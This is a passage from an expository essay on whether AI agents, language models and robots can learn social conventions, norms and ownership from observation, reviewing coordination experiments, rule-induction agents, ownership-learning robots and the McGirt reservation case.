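The "culture" prompt helped a great deal. On the question about times of the week, it raised the models' score to 4.74 out of 5, and they chose Saturday night nearly every time. Aharon and colleagues attribute the gain to culture, but the prompt also changed who the partner was. In the plain version of the coordination task, they told each model that its partner was another language model. In the "culture" version, they told it that it came from Nottingham and that its partner was a human from Nottingham. So at least part of the original failure may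 have come from models following the instructions and trying to match other models. If so, the plain version understated how well the models could identify human focal points, because it didn't ask them to match a human.

Local knowledge can also mislead. The larger GPT-oss model, given the "culture" prompt and high reasoning effort, often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league. It also chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour. A visitor who had read about Nottingham but never lived there might make the same mistake.

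### Agreement with whom?

Models can have a high coordination index and still disagree with people. Suppose the ten villagers again choose the stream eight times and the hedge twice, while ten models choose the hedge eight times and the stream twice. Both groups score 3.2, but a villager and a model match with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, half as often as two villagers do.

Something similar happened when the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida by a wide margin and scored 2.88 when coordinating. A prompt that recommended the option most different from the others brought the models' score to 2.86, but they achieved this by choosing Ontario, the only option in Canada. Comparing the scores alone would miss this difference in what people and models chose.

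Aharon and colleagues tested this directly by mixing answers from people with answers from the larger GPT-oss model. When the task was to coordinate, the mixed group scored 0.54 lower than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The "culture" prompt reduced these differences to 0.09 and 0.49. The prompt therefore made the model's answers more like people's as well as more uniform, though a sizeable gap remained in Nottingham.

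For boundaries, this matters more than whether models coordinate with one another. Machines that all treated the hedge as the edge of Ann's land would coordinate perfectly, but they would all trespass if the villagers treated the stream as the edge.

### Drawing a line across a table

The lists of options involve no conflict of interest, since neither partner cares which option they match on. Ann and Ben do have a conflict over land, because each would rather have the better pasture. Aharon and colleagues also used the Bargaining Table, a game that includes this kind of conflict. Two players, blue and orange, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board that also holds several discs. Without communicating, each assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree about a disc worth v, the player they assigned it to gets v and the other gets nothing. If they disagree, both lose 0.2v.

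Any division that both players accept is an equilibrium, because a player who contests a disc alone incurs a penalty. With five discs there are 2⁵ = 32 such divisions, and the payoffs don't determine which one the players will reach. One natural solution is to give each disc to the nearer player, which puts the border halfway between the two squares.

On one of the boards, the players' squares are in the same row, in columns 2 and 9. Two discs worth 3 each lie nearer the first player, and discs worth 3, 1 and 2 lie nearer the second. If both follow the halfway line, each gets 6. If both claim everything, each loses 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. If only the first player claims everything, the first gets 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 4.8 and the second gets −1.2. So neither gains by crossing the line while the other respects it.

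The line is fragile, however, because the penalty is small. Suppose you think your opponent will leave a certain disc to you with probability p. Claiming it is worth pv − 0.2(1 − p)v on average, and leaving it is worth −0.2pv. Claiming is better whenever p is more than 1/7, so a selfish player should give up a disc only if at least 6/7 sure that the other player will claim it.

Real players were evidently less predictable than that. Aharon and colleagues tested programs against the recorded choices of 93 university students. A program playing blue that gave each disc to the nearer player earned 31.7 in total, while its human opponents earned 33.9. A program that claimed every disc earned 37.5, while its opponents earned −11.1. Claiming everything earned more because people sometimes gave up discs on their own side, or at least didn't claim them consistently.

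GPT-oss-120B behaved much more like the first program, although its instructions never mentioned distance. It earned about 29 and the people it played earned about 32, for a combined 61, compared with 51 when people played each other. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned nearly as much, but the people it played earned only about 19. More reasoning again made no difference.

As a model of territory, the game shows that a language model can often settle on a division that suits people when nobody has set a boundary. But the game leaves out history, which set the border in the fable of the dry river. For example, the halfway rule gives Ben a field next to his house even if Ann holds title to it.

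Aharon and colleagues found a comparable limit when they asked models to use a map to predict where 65 missing hikers had been found. Their best prompt about landmarks and human movement reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres in the 36 cases that GPT-5.5 had classified as ending near a salient feature. Over all 65 cases, it reduced the average error by only 11 metres. Salience helps a learner find a boundary that follows a landmark, but a surveyor's line across an open field may not follow one.

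### Conventions that form among models

In the experiments so far, models had to find a solution on the first attempt. Most conventions have a history, and a newcomer can adjust to what others do. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studies this process with the naming game, in which randomly chosen pairs repeatedly try to say the same name.

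Each group in the experiment consisted of 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two copies each chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its own last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a group. In three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15, where a round is enough interactions to give each copy one turn on average. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, at a similar speed.

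In one test, groups of Llama 3.1 copies favoured the letter M over Q, even though the letters were equally good and copies chose each about half the time on their first turn. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to the way the model responded to its history. After trying M, then Q, and failing both times, a copy went back to M in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q, then M, it went back to Q in only 45%. Testing single copies with no memory would have missed this bias.

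Flint Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always used a rival letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. Experiments with people had suggested a tipping point of about 25%. Among models, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. The 2% figure came from Llama 3 in groups of 48, where it amounts to one dissenter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any dissenters. A conventional boundary learned by a group of models might therefore be much easier or much harder to move than the same boundary among people.

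Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that these results may only reflect the models' training data. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that everyone would converge. Models trained on the research on conventions could reproduce its findings, and this would look the same as forming a convention spontaneously. They also object that the simulation reduces an agent's list of words to the last successful one, which makes repetition trivial.

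*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery et al., 2025) points out that the game appears to each model to have only two players. Repeating the first successful letter works for two players, but in a group it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. The reply adds that a model repeating a known outcome would not be expected to give up an established letter when a few dissenters appear.

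A simple calculation supports them on this point. On their second turn, copies of Llama 3.1 nearly always repeated a choice that had succeeded and switched to the partner's letter after a failure. If every copy always did this, the group would never agree. When a copy that says Q meets one that says M, both switch, and the group contains as many Qs as before. Agreement therefore depends on how copies respond to longer histories, which the advice to repeat a success doesn't cover.

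Two later papers bear on the same dispute. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) removed the explicit rewards, and groups of GPT-4o still converged. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaced live models with stored records of how they respond to recent interactions, and this closely reproduced the original groups' behaviour. Using stored responses involves no looking ahead to the end of the game, so agreement doesn't require such foresight. But the recorded responses came from trained models and may still depend heavily on what those models had read about coordination.

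Barrie and Törnberg's objection is therefore strong against the claim that models invent the practice of coordinating, but weak against the claim that they can learn a particular convention. A model may have learned from the research literature that groups settle on a name, but it had to learn from its own encounters that this group would settle on M. Prior learning influences human players too. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes.

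It is less clear whether the result is a convention in Lewis's sense, because models with no information that a population exists can't expect everyone in it to conform. They resemble Burge's isolated speakers, who follow a convention without recognizing it as one.

### What people count as money

Money, unlike the letters in the naming game, has rights and duties attached to it, and it is the standard example on both sides of the debate between Searle and the equilibrium theorists. If the word "money" names an equilibrium, people should apply it to whatever others currently accept in exchange, and stop when that acceptance ends. Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025), in *Money on My Mind*, tested this in four studies of people recruited online.

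In the first experiment, 195 people read about "post-America", a society that has survived the collapse of the United States. Its members trade with shells or cigarettes and no longer use dollar bills. Participants rated the statement "This is money" from 1 (totally disagree) to 6 (totally agree). Shells and cigarettes averaged 4.48 when people in the story traded with them and 1.62 when they didn't. This result fits both accounts of institutions.

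Ratings of the defunct dollar bills averaged 3.75, near the midpoint of 3.5, but few participants were undecided. 37% totally agreed that the bills were money, and 28% totally disagreed. Nearly all of those who rejected the bills accepted the shells or cigarettes, compared with only 58% of those who accepted the bills.

Familiarity with dollars doesn't explain this split. In the second study, 206 people learned about an imaginary island whose currency, "kayan", consisted of X-shaped objects until the islanders switched to shells. The abandoned objects averaged 3.68 and the shells 4.32. Across the two studies, about 40% of participants relied only on an object's current place in society, 25% relied only on its makers' intentions, and 30% relied on both. Having studied economics made no detectable difference.

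In the third study, 198 participants judged eight objects that differed in three features that normally go together: whether their makers had intended them as money, whether people now traded with them, and whether society recognized them as money. Recognition raised the ratings by about 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for use and 1.1 for original purpose. An object with recognition alone averaged 3.86, above the midpoint, while one with use alone averaged 3.17, below it. For 42% of participants, use as a medium of exchange was enough to make something money.

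In the fourth study, people listing properties of money mentioned physical ones, such as being green or made of paper, more often than social ones, such as being a medium of exchange. But other participants rated the social properties as more central to what money is, and mostly explained them by the community's current rules and practices. They explained the physical properties by the intentions of whoever made the money. The study also repeated the post-America test, with broadly similar results.

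These findings are some evidence against the claim that institutional terms name equilibria, at least as a claim about what ordinary speakers mean. Many people still called the old bills money, even though the bills were no longer part of the equilibrium. Recognition without use also counted for more than use without recognition, which is closer to what Searle would predict.

Equilibrium theorists have a fair answer to part of this, because an equilibrium also covers situations that seldom arise. Hardly anyone pays with a one-cent euro coin, but a shopkeeper may still accept one, and participants who read that society recognizes an object may have inferred that they could spend it. Guala and colleagues suggest something similar. Their study described recognition as coming from both local norms and the government, so it can't show which of the two mattered. It therefore can't settle the case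 of de Soto's landholders, whom only their neighbours recognize.

The result for the old bills may come from an ambiguity in the word "money", which can mean a role in society or the kind of object made to fill that role. A museum can display Roman money that no shop would take. In the first study, participants also rated whether each object "counts as money in post-America". The old bills averaged 1.57, and the shells and cigarettes in use averaged 5.61. Once the question specified a society, the disagreement almost disappeared. Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C" seems to capture how people talk about a current status better than the word "money" alone does, though the ratings don't show whether that status depends on acceptance or on an equilibrium.

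Guala also holds that people can be wrong about their own institutions. If so, a survey of how they use the word "money" can't refute a theory of what money is. But under this defence, the theory that "money" names an equilibrium becomes a proposal about how social scientists should classify things, and no longer predicts how other people will use the word.

That matters for a system that learns institutional words from human text, because the text will contain both uses. The problem probably extends beyond money. Guala and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied more on collective recognition than on function when deciding whether individuals formed a group, a question close to membership. Villagers may likewise keep calling a field "Ann's" for years after she has sold it. A machine that needs permission to cross the field has to find out who now counts as the field's owner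 under the valley's rules.

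## Experiments with agents and robots that learn norms and ownership by observation

A machine that practises in a simulation before working in Ann's valley may learn to respect the wrong boundary if the simulation doesn't specify which one the villagers use. Since about 2018, researchers have tested how much of a real community a learner needs to observe to avoid this mistake. The early experiments used small neural networks that had no prior information about human life, while several of the later ones use language models.

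### Learning which side to drive on

In self-play, copies of a program play a game with one another and adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. This works well for Go, because in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the training finds. It matters a great deal in a coordination game, where players need to follow the same equilibrium. For example, simulated cars may learn to avoid each other by all driving on the left, but a car that did this on an American road would crash because the other drivers keep to the right.

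Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, proposed giving the program a few observations of the community it will join. Each observation pairs a situation s with the action a that a member of the community took in it. The program then trains to maximize

expected reward in self-play + λ × Σ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the program itself would take action a in situation s, the sum covers all the observations, and λ sets their weight. The first term favours playing well, and the second favours acting as the community did.

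The method assumes that the community is already playing some equilibrium. A few observations may be enough for a program to learn which of two ways of driving the community has adopted. They are too few for it to learn how to drive, but it can learn that through self-play.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in three simulated worlds. In the first, ten agents travelled around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent trained in one kind of group did badly when placed in the other. New agents that combined self-play with 20 observations, two of each driver, learned the convention of the group they were about to join. Agents that only imitated the observations never learned to drive well.

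In the second world, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so agents that trained separately could not understand each other. A fairly small number of observations solved this problem too. Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, who needed only three symbols, but it failed for the listener, who also had to learn how to move.

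The third world was a stag hunt, in which each player got 5 points if both reached the stag together and 1 point for gathering a plant alone. Self-play never led to joint hunting, because hunting is a bad choice while the other player is still learning. Agents that had observed a community of hunters often learned to hunt, and they earned more points than pairs trained together without observations. So a newcomer can learn a convention by observation that it would almost certainly not have arrived at alone.

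Observations are easier to collect if they don't have to include the situation. A French driver in England can see that cars keep left without knowing where any of them is going. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) adds a second network that learns to distinguish the community's actions from the program's, while the program trains to make its actions indistinguishable from the community's. With this addition, as few as two observations that include both situation and action could be enough.

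Tucker and colleagues explain the saving by counting possible rules. Suppose a valley has ten fields and the villagers cross some of them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules about which fields one may cross. If the newcomer knows that people cross exactly five fields, 252 rules remain, and if they cross only one, ten remain. But the newcomer can't work out which fields they are from the number alone, and has to see somebody at a particular field.

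In all these games, the players want the same thing and only need to agree on how to get it. Lerer and Peysakhovich did not test their method on games with partly conflicting interests, such as the property game, and leave these to later work. There is no obvious reason the method would fail in the property game, since following the community's rule is still each player's best choice.

### What silly rules are good for

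Unlike a driver who breaks the rule of the road, who usually suffers for it at once, a trespasser suffers only if somebody responds. A newcomer who has never seen anyone punished can't easily tell whether anybody would. Some researchers think trivial rules help newcomers work this out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) call a rule "silly" if it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as a rule about what colour to wear to a funeral. Rules against theft or violence are "important". In their simulation, agents chose between staying in a group and retreating to a safer but possibly poorer life outside it, based on whether they thought the group enforced its important rules. When agents became less confident in enforcement, groups that also had silly rules kept more of their members, provided that the silly rules took little effort to follow. If theft comes up once a year and the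 dress code comes up every week, a newcomer can find out within a month whether the group enforces rules.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gave agents the harder task of learning to enforce rules from scratch. The agents moved around a grid eating berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries and could hardly tell which one had poisoned it.

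In some groups, the poisonous berry was taboo, and any agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the others. Agents could punish one another with a beam that took 35 points from its target and 20 from its user. If the target had broken the taboo, the user also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Given a probability p that the target has broken the taboo, the expected gain from punishing is 15p − 20(1 − p), which is positive only if p is more than 4/7. Other groups had a second taboo, on a harmless berry, with the same penalties and rewards.

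The taboo on the poisonous berry made agents better off, because they could learn to avoid the berry from immediate punishment but barely from the delayed illness. When the silly taboo was added, agents learned to punish offenders and comply with the taboos faster and more stably, and they did better still in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues had predicted this because punishing takes practice, and the skill is the same for either taboo. If beginners eat berries at random, a second taboo roughly doubles the number of offenders they can practise on.

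The argument gives a newcomer some reason to attend to small rules in the valley, such as which gate to use or how to greet a neighbour. But the inference from silly rules to important ones works only if the same people enforce both, and neighbours who scold people for leaving gates open may do nothing about trespass. The agents also had to learn how to enforce rules that the game had already set, and the game determined who was guilty and rewarded agents for punishing them. Köster and colleagues compare this with medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules and private individuals enforced them.

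A newcomer also can't always tell which rules are silly. Köster and colleagues mention cooks in parts of Latin America who add ash when they prepare maize and generally explain it only as tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can kill. A machine that ignored every rule whose purpose it couldn't identify would sometimes ignore a rule that prevents serious harm.

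### Inferring rules from what people refrain from doing

Silly-rule agents could see who had broken a rule, because offenders changed colour. In Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, the newcomer gets no such help and sees no punishments either. It has to infer the rules from how others behave. (A Markov game is a game in which several players act repeatedly and each action can change the state of their shared world.)

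The agents pick apples beside a river. As the river gets dirtier, the apples grow back more slowly, so some agent has to clean it. Colours on the ground mark parts of the land as particular agents' territory but, like Searle's line of stones, they can't stop other agents from walking in and picking the apples.

The newcomer considers 68 possible rules. Some are prohibitions, such as "don't step onto a square that has apples and lies in someone else's territory". Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline, such as "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it within 20 steps". The newcomer learns as follows:

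1. It starts by giving each rule a low probability of being in force.
2. For each rule, it works out how likely another agent would be to take each possible action, first if the rule were in force and then if it weren't. It assumes that agents usually do what serves them best within the rules.
3. When it sees what the agent does, it updates the probability of each rule by Bayes' rule.
4. It obeys the rules whose probability has passed a threshold.

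Suppose Ben is hungry and there are apples just across the line. He takes them 80% of the time if no rule forbids it, and 10% of the time if one does. A newcomer who starts out 5% sure that there is a rule will be 19% sure after seeing Ben turn back once. If he turns back three more times, this rises to 52%, 83% and then 96%. If he then takes the apples after all, it falls to 73%. If there had been no apples across the line, his turning back would not have been evidence of a rule, because he would have had no reason to cross.

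This calculation requires a good idea of what Ben wants. If he just doesn't like apples, the newcomer will wrongly conclude that he is obeying a rule. The newcomer also assumes that everyone knows and follows the same rules. That is often false, but it makes learning much faster, because whatever Ann does is also evidence about the rules for Ben.

In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five of the 68 rules. After 300 steps, it was at least 95% sure of 83% of those rules on average. According to Oldenburg and Tan, methods that learn habits by trial and error instead of reasoning about rules need millions of steps.

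But the newcomer also accepted roughly nine false rules alongside about four real ones, so only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. Some of the false rules were near-duplicates of real rules with a different threshold. Others prohibited things that never happened for reasons unrelated to any rule. For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. It had never seen anyone do so, but only because the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty. A newcomer to Ann's valley might similarly conclude that a steep slope is private because no one ever grazes sheep on it.

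The newcomer also missed a real obligation. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner around the grid to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer was still only about 40% sure that the rule existed. It could not distinguish a duty that people find hard to fulfil from one that they don't have, which is the problem Hindriks raises with littering.

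These two kinds of mistake have different consequences for a machine that must respect boundaries. If it infers too many prohibitions, it will keep off land that anyone may cross, which is inconvenient but seldom harms anyone. If it misses an obligation, it may use a field without paying the rent.

Obligations were also harder to pass on. In a further experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and a beginner replaced each one that died. The prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600, partly because only agents in the same role could demonstrate them. When three beginners started with no established rules, they still converged on shared rules, many of them silly.

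The experiment shows that a learner can learn a rule of territory from others' behaviour, without anyone punishing trespassers or explaining the rule. The colours on the ground indicated whose territory was whose, so the experiment does not show that a learner can work that out.

### Finding out who has authority

In many communities, a chief, a council or a court announces the rules, and a newcomer has to find out whose announcements count. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) studied this simple form of the question of jurisdiction in *Normative Modules*, using an agent built on the language model GPT-4 in an imaginary farming community called Skymeadow.

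Each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The other members are simple programs that all follow the same chieftain, except in one experiment, where there is only one chieftain and they all ignore it. They also criticize anyone who harvests the wrong fruit. The newcomer's only instruction is to be a good citizen.

The "normative module" is an addition to the newcomer's program that makes it consider, before it acts, whether the community would criticize the action and whether each chieftain would. The module gives every chieftain a weight and adjusts the weights with the weighted majority algorithm, which lowers the weight of a source that makes wrong predictions. If each error halves the weight, for example, a chieftain whose announcements have failed to match the community's criticism three times has one eighth of the original weight. The newcomer then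 relies most on the chieftain who best predicts the community's criticism.

When all the members followed one of several chieftains, the newcomer with the module obeyed that chieftain at least 90% of the time in every setting. The newcomer without the module often failed to settle on the right fruit. When everyone else ignored the only chieftain, the newcomer with the module learned to do the same if there were five other members, and almost never obeyed. With only one other member, it often obeyed. The newcomer without the module kept obeying even though the others criticized it for this.

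This is encouraging, because a machine could easily make the second newcomer's mistake of assuming that someone who has a title and gives instructions also has authority. But the experiment was small. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting three times, the members never disagreed with one another, and the only rule was which fruit to pick. The members' statements were also poor evidence of what they were doing. In one conversation, four agents urged one another to remember what the elders taught about harvesting a variety of fruit, and then all four picked bananas.

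The module also treats authority as a matter of whom people follow. This fits an equilibrium theory well and would probably identify which of two village elders people listen to. It would work less well for a court that has legal authority over a district where most people ignore it. The newcomer would learn to ignore the court too, and might not expect the police to enforce its rulings. If half the district followed one court and half another, the weights would depend on which half the newcomer happened to meet.

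### A robot that learns from "that's mine"

The agents described so far had to learn general rules. A robot that tidies a house also needs particular facts, because it can't put away Casey's mug until it knows which mug is Casey's. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes an early system that learns both, which was run on a two-armed robot called Baxter.

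When a person says "Don't, that's Casey's!" to a robot that is picking up a mug, the robot learns that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must not pick up this mug, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The system stores these separately, as a probability that each person owns each object, a list of permissions for particular objects, and a set of general rules. One such rule, "forbid trash if ownedBy any", means that the robot must not throw away anything that somebody owns.

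Each kind of knowledge helps with the others. After several people have stopped the robot from picking up particular objects, it looks for the simplest rule that covers the forbidden objects and excludes the permitted ones. It guesses owners from an object's position, its colour and who last handled it, and it can also infer an owner from a rule. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that a mug is Casey's, a 20% chance that it is Dana's and a 40% chance that nobody owns it. If its only rule about throwing things away is not to throw away what people own, and someone stops it from throwing away the mug, the chance that the mug is Casey's rises to 0.4/0.6, or 67%.

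Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three agents owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. After learning the owners of half the blocks, the system predicted ownership of the rest with about 90% accuracy. But the simulation made this fairly easy, because each owner's blocks lay close together, and owners handled their blocks about once every 10 seconds, while others touched them about once every 1,000 seconds. Nobody borrowed anything for long, and Tan and colleagues left rules about borrowing to future work.

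In one task, the system learned the rules without learning most of the facts about ownership. It had to collect every block it was allowed to, and the rules it learned were right for 97.5% of the permissions, but it was right about ownership only 34% of the time. Only one agent objected to having blocks picked up, so the system learned little about who owned the other blocks. It didn't need to know that to do the task well, but it would have done poorly if the task or the rules had changed.

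A video of the real robot shows a more serious limit. The first user tells Baxter that an object is his, and Baxter refuses to throw it away for a second user. When the second user claims to be the object's only owner, Baxter accepts this and throws it away. If two people simply claim the same object, the system records them as joint owners. A thief could therefore overcome the robot's refusal by falsely claiming to own the object.

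### Asking when the evidence runs out

Service robots can use a language model's general knowledge of who tends to own what. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes COIN, a system for a household robot that has to obey requests such as "bring me my cup". COIN gives GPT-4o a short description of each member of the household, a summary of who has used the object, and a list of similar and nearby objects. The model scores each person from 0 to 1 as a possible owner. Several people can have high scores, because they may own the object together.

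The scores are not reliable probabilities, so COIN uses conformal prediction to decide when to trust them. It uses objects whose owners it already knows to find a cut-off that would have included a true owner at least 80% of the time. For a new object, everyone who scores above the cut-off is a possible owner. If their scores are not high enough, the robot asks a person about the object and treats the answer as settled. It asks first about the object it is least sure of.

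The 80% guarantee holds only if the new objects resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, so someone must first tell the system who owns a representative sample of objects. The cut-off depends on the highest-scoring true owner, so the guarantee for a shared object covers only one of its owners, but Hashimoto and colleagues state it as if it covered them all.

The test used a simulated home with 34 objects and three people: an office worker named Bob, a homemaker named Mary, and their son Tom. The researchers assigned each object's owners by hand, then generated a week of activity to match. Some objects were used only by their owner, others were used about equally by several owners, and a third group was also borrowed by other people with a set probability. The table shows how often each method identified exactly the right set of owners.

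| Method | Exactly right | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| The last person to use it | 58.8% | 0 |
| The person who uses it most | 64.7% | 0 |
| COIN without questions | 57.4% | 0 |
| COIN without the usage history | 98.8% | 32.5 |
| COIN without the personal descriptions | 98.5% | 33.3 |
| COIN | 98.8% | 28.4 |

COIN's 98.8% accuracy therefore comes mostly from asking questions. It asked about 28 of the 34 objects and inferred the owners of only about six. Without questions, it did worse than the simple rule that things belong to whoever uses them most. The usage history did not change the final accuracy, but it saved about four questions.

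As one would expect, borrowing made ownership harder to learn by observation. The last-user rule was right about every object that only one person used, but about only 60% of those that people sometimes borrowed. The most-frequent-user rule did better, at 73%, because in this home people borrowed things less often than owners used them. By asking questions, COIN was right about 99% of the borrowed objects. It would presumably have done much worse if borrowers had kept things for months, or if the person answering had been mistaken or dishonest.

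In one run, COIN also wrongly identified Tom's cup as Mary's. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that the system uses its inferences about other objects as evidence, so mistakes can reinforce one another. The same can happen with land. A newcomer who wrongly believes that Ann owns three fields in a row will easily believe that she owns the fourth.

### Watching without asking

Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, describe a robot that infers who owns objects by watching people use them, without asking. It moves around an office, recognizes people and objects when it sees them again, and records who does what with which object. When someone says "Go to Simba's mug", a language model uses these records to decide who owns each mug. The model is instructed to treat drinking from a mug as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it, and to give more weight to repeated use. It can also answer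 that an object is shared or that its owner is unknown.

Huber and colleagues first tested COOL on a fictional day at an office, which a language model wrote and the researchers corrected. COOL answered 100% of the ownership questions correctly. Without access to the records of who had handled what, it answered 33% correctly. Three simpler methods scored 0%, including a language model that received the database as plain text.

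These percentages are less conclusive than they look because only five of the 79 questions were about ownership. A system that was right 55% of the time would get all five right about once in 20 attempts. Huber and colleagues repeated the test three times, which shows that the answers were stable but adds little evidence about other questions. The simpler methods' low scores are weak evidence for the same reason.

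A larger test used three hours of a television sitcom and 30 questions about who owned what. COOL answered 84% correctly, though it had to recognize the characters and objects for itself. When the researchers swapped half of the characters' identities in its records, its accuracy fell to 50%.

They also used a real four-legged robot, which watched ten people and 20 objects in an office for ten hours. In four tasks that depended on ownership, it went to the right object in 90% to 100% of the runs. In one task, the robot had seen two similar backpacks with two different people, and someone then moved one of the backpacks. When asked for a backpack by its owner's name, the robot found the right one in nine runs out of ten, so it was not merely associating objects with places.

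But in these tasks, the right answer was the person the robot had seen with the backpack. The system's instructions also tell it to infer ownership from use, so the tests mostly measured how well it could recognize and remember people's behaviour. They did not test whether use is a good guide to ownership. If Simba had borrowed the backpack from Nemo for the week, the robot would probably have taken it to be Simba's, or called it shared. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that the ownership of borrowed and briefly handled objects remains uncertain, and suggest adding name labels or letting the robot ask.

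The robot also chooses where to look, preferring rooms where things often change and people handle objects. This is a sensible way to collect evidence quickly, and the robot also revisits rooms it hasn't seen for a while. Even so, an owner who leaves her things alone will produce very little evidence. In Ann's valley, a robot like this would learn a lot about the tenants and hardly anything about a landlady who lives in the city.

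### Owners nobody disputes

Guessing an owner is easier when there are few candidates. Tan and colleagues' simulation and COIN's household each had three, so identifying an object's sole owner takes at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information, compared with about 9 for a parcel in the valley with 500 possible owners. None of the tests included a sale, a gift or an inheritance, so a system could do well with only the concept "the person who usually uses this".

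For a household robot, this concept may be good enough. When Bob asks for "my laptop", he wants the one he works on, and the robot should bring it even if it belongs to his employer. But if Bob asks the robot to sell the laptop, the robot has to determine who has title to it. COIN and COOL were built for the first kind of request, so failing at the second is not a flaw in them, but their scores are not evidence that a machine can learn title by watching.

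The researchers who built these systems always knew who the owner was, because they had decided it or chosen evidence that made it clear. This is a reasonable way to begin, since a test needs correct answers, but it leaves out cases in which people who know all the facts about use still disagree about who owns something. Suppose Bob and Mary each claim a painting in the hall. Tan and colleagues' robot would record them as joint owners. COIN would ask someone and accept the answer. COOL would look for the person who handles the painting most, who may only be the person who dusts it. To decide between Bob and Mary, a robot would need information about how the painting came into the house and which rules determine ownership.

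## Legal cases in which practice and legal status came apart

A court would settle a dispute like Bob and Mary's by looking at how the painting came into the house and which rules apply. In some court cases, nearly everyone had acted for decades as if the answer were different from the court's. These cases are a harder test of learning by observation than a simulated household, because no researcher chose the right answer in advance.

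### A reservation in Tulsa

In 1997, Oklahoma convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of sexual crimes against a four-year-old girl. According to the Oklahoma Bar Association, McGirt argued that the crimes had taken place on the Creek Nation's reservation, and that under the federal Major Crimes Act he should have faced trial in federal court. The United States had promised the Creek this land in the 1830s, but by 1997 the land included most of the city of Tulsa.

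Anyone who had watched how people behaved on the land at issue in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* would have concluded that it was an ordinary part of Oklahoma. Chief Justice Roberts (2020), dissenting, listed the evidence: the state had exercised unquestioned jurisdiction for more than a hundred years, tribal members made up at most about 15% of the population, and until a few years before the case, the Creek Nation itself had acknowledged that it no longer had a reservation. Federal statutes would have done little to correct that conclusion, since they repeatedly called such areas "former" reservations. Dorsey's *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), a law firm's account, adds that the state had never acknowledged the reservation.

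In July 2020, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the reservation still existed, so Oklahoma had no authority to try McGirt. Congress had broken up the tribe's land and stripped its government of most of its powers, but it had never clearly ended the reservation. Gaylord News' *Supreme Court affirms Muscogee (Creek) reservation status* quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion that if Congress wants to withdraw its promises, "it must say so". The state's long record of prosecutions made no difference. According to CUNY's *Case Summary McGirt v. Oklahoma*, the majority held that unlawful acts can't amend the law, even if "performed long enough and with sufficient vigor".

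Roberts argued that a century of practice was evidence of what Congress meant to do around 1900, when it was dismantling the tribal governments. He did not argue that the practice itself had moved the boundary, and he wrote that nobody in the case was claiming that a state could shrink a federal reservation. Legislators at the time expected reservations to disappear and didn't always spell out what would happen to their borders. In earlier cases, courts had therefore considered how officials later treated the land and who settled there, as well as the statutes. The majority would look at such evidence only to clear up an ambiguous term. So the justices disagreed about how much an observer can infer from practice, and the dissenters' reasoning on this point seems closer to a statistician's.

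But the practice was weaker evidence than its length suggests, because each prosecutor and judge was largely following the ones before. If the first officials misread the statutes when Oklahoma became a state in 1907, their successors would have repeated the mistake, and the thousands of prosecutions over the next century would have added almost no evidence.

### What changed after the ruling

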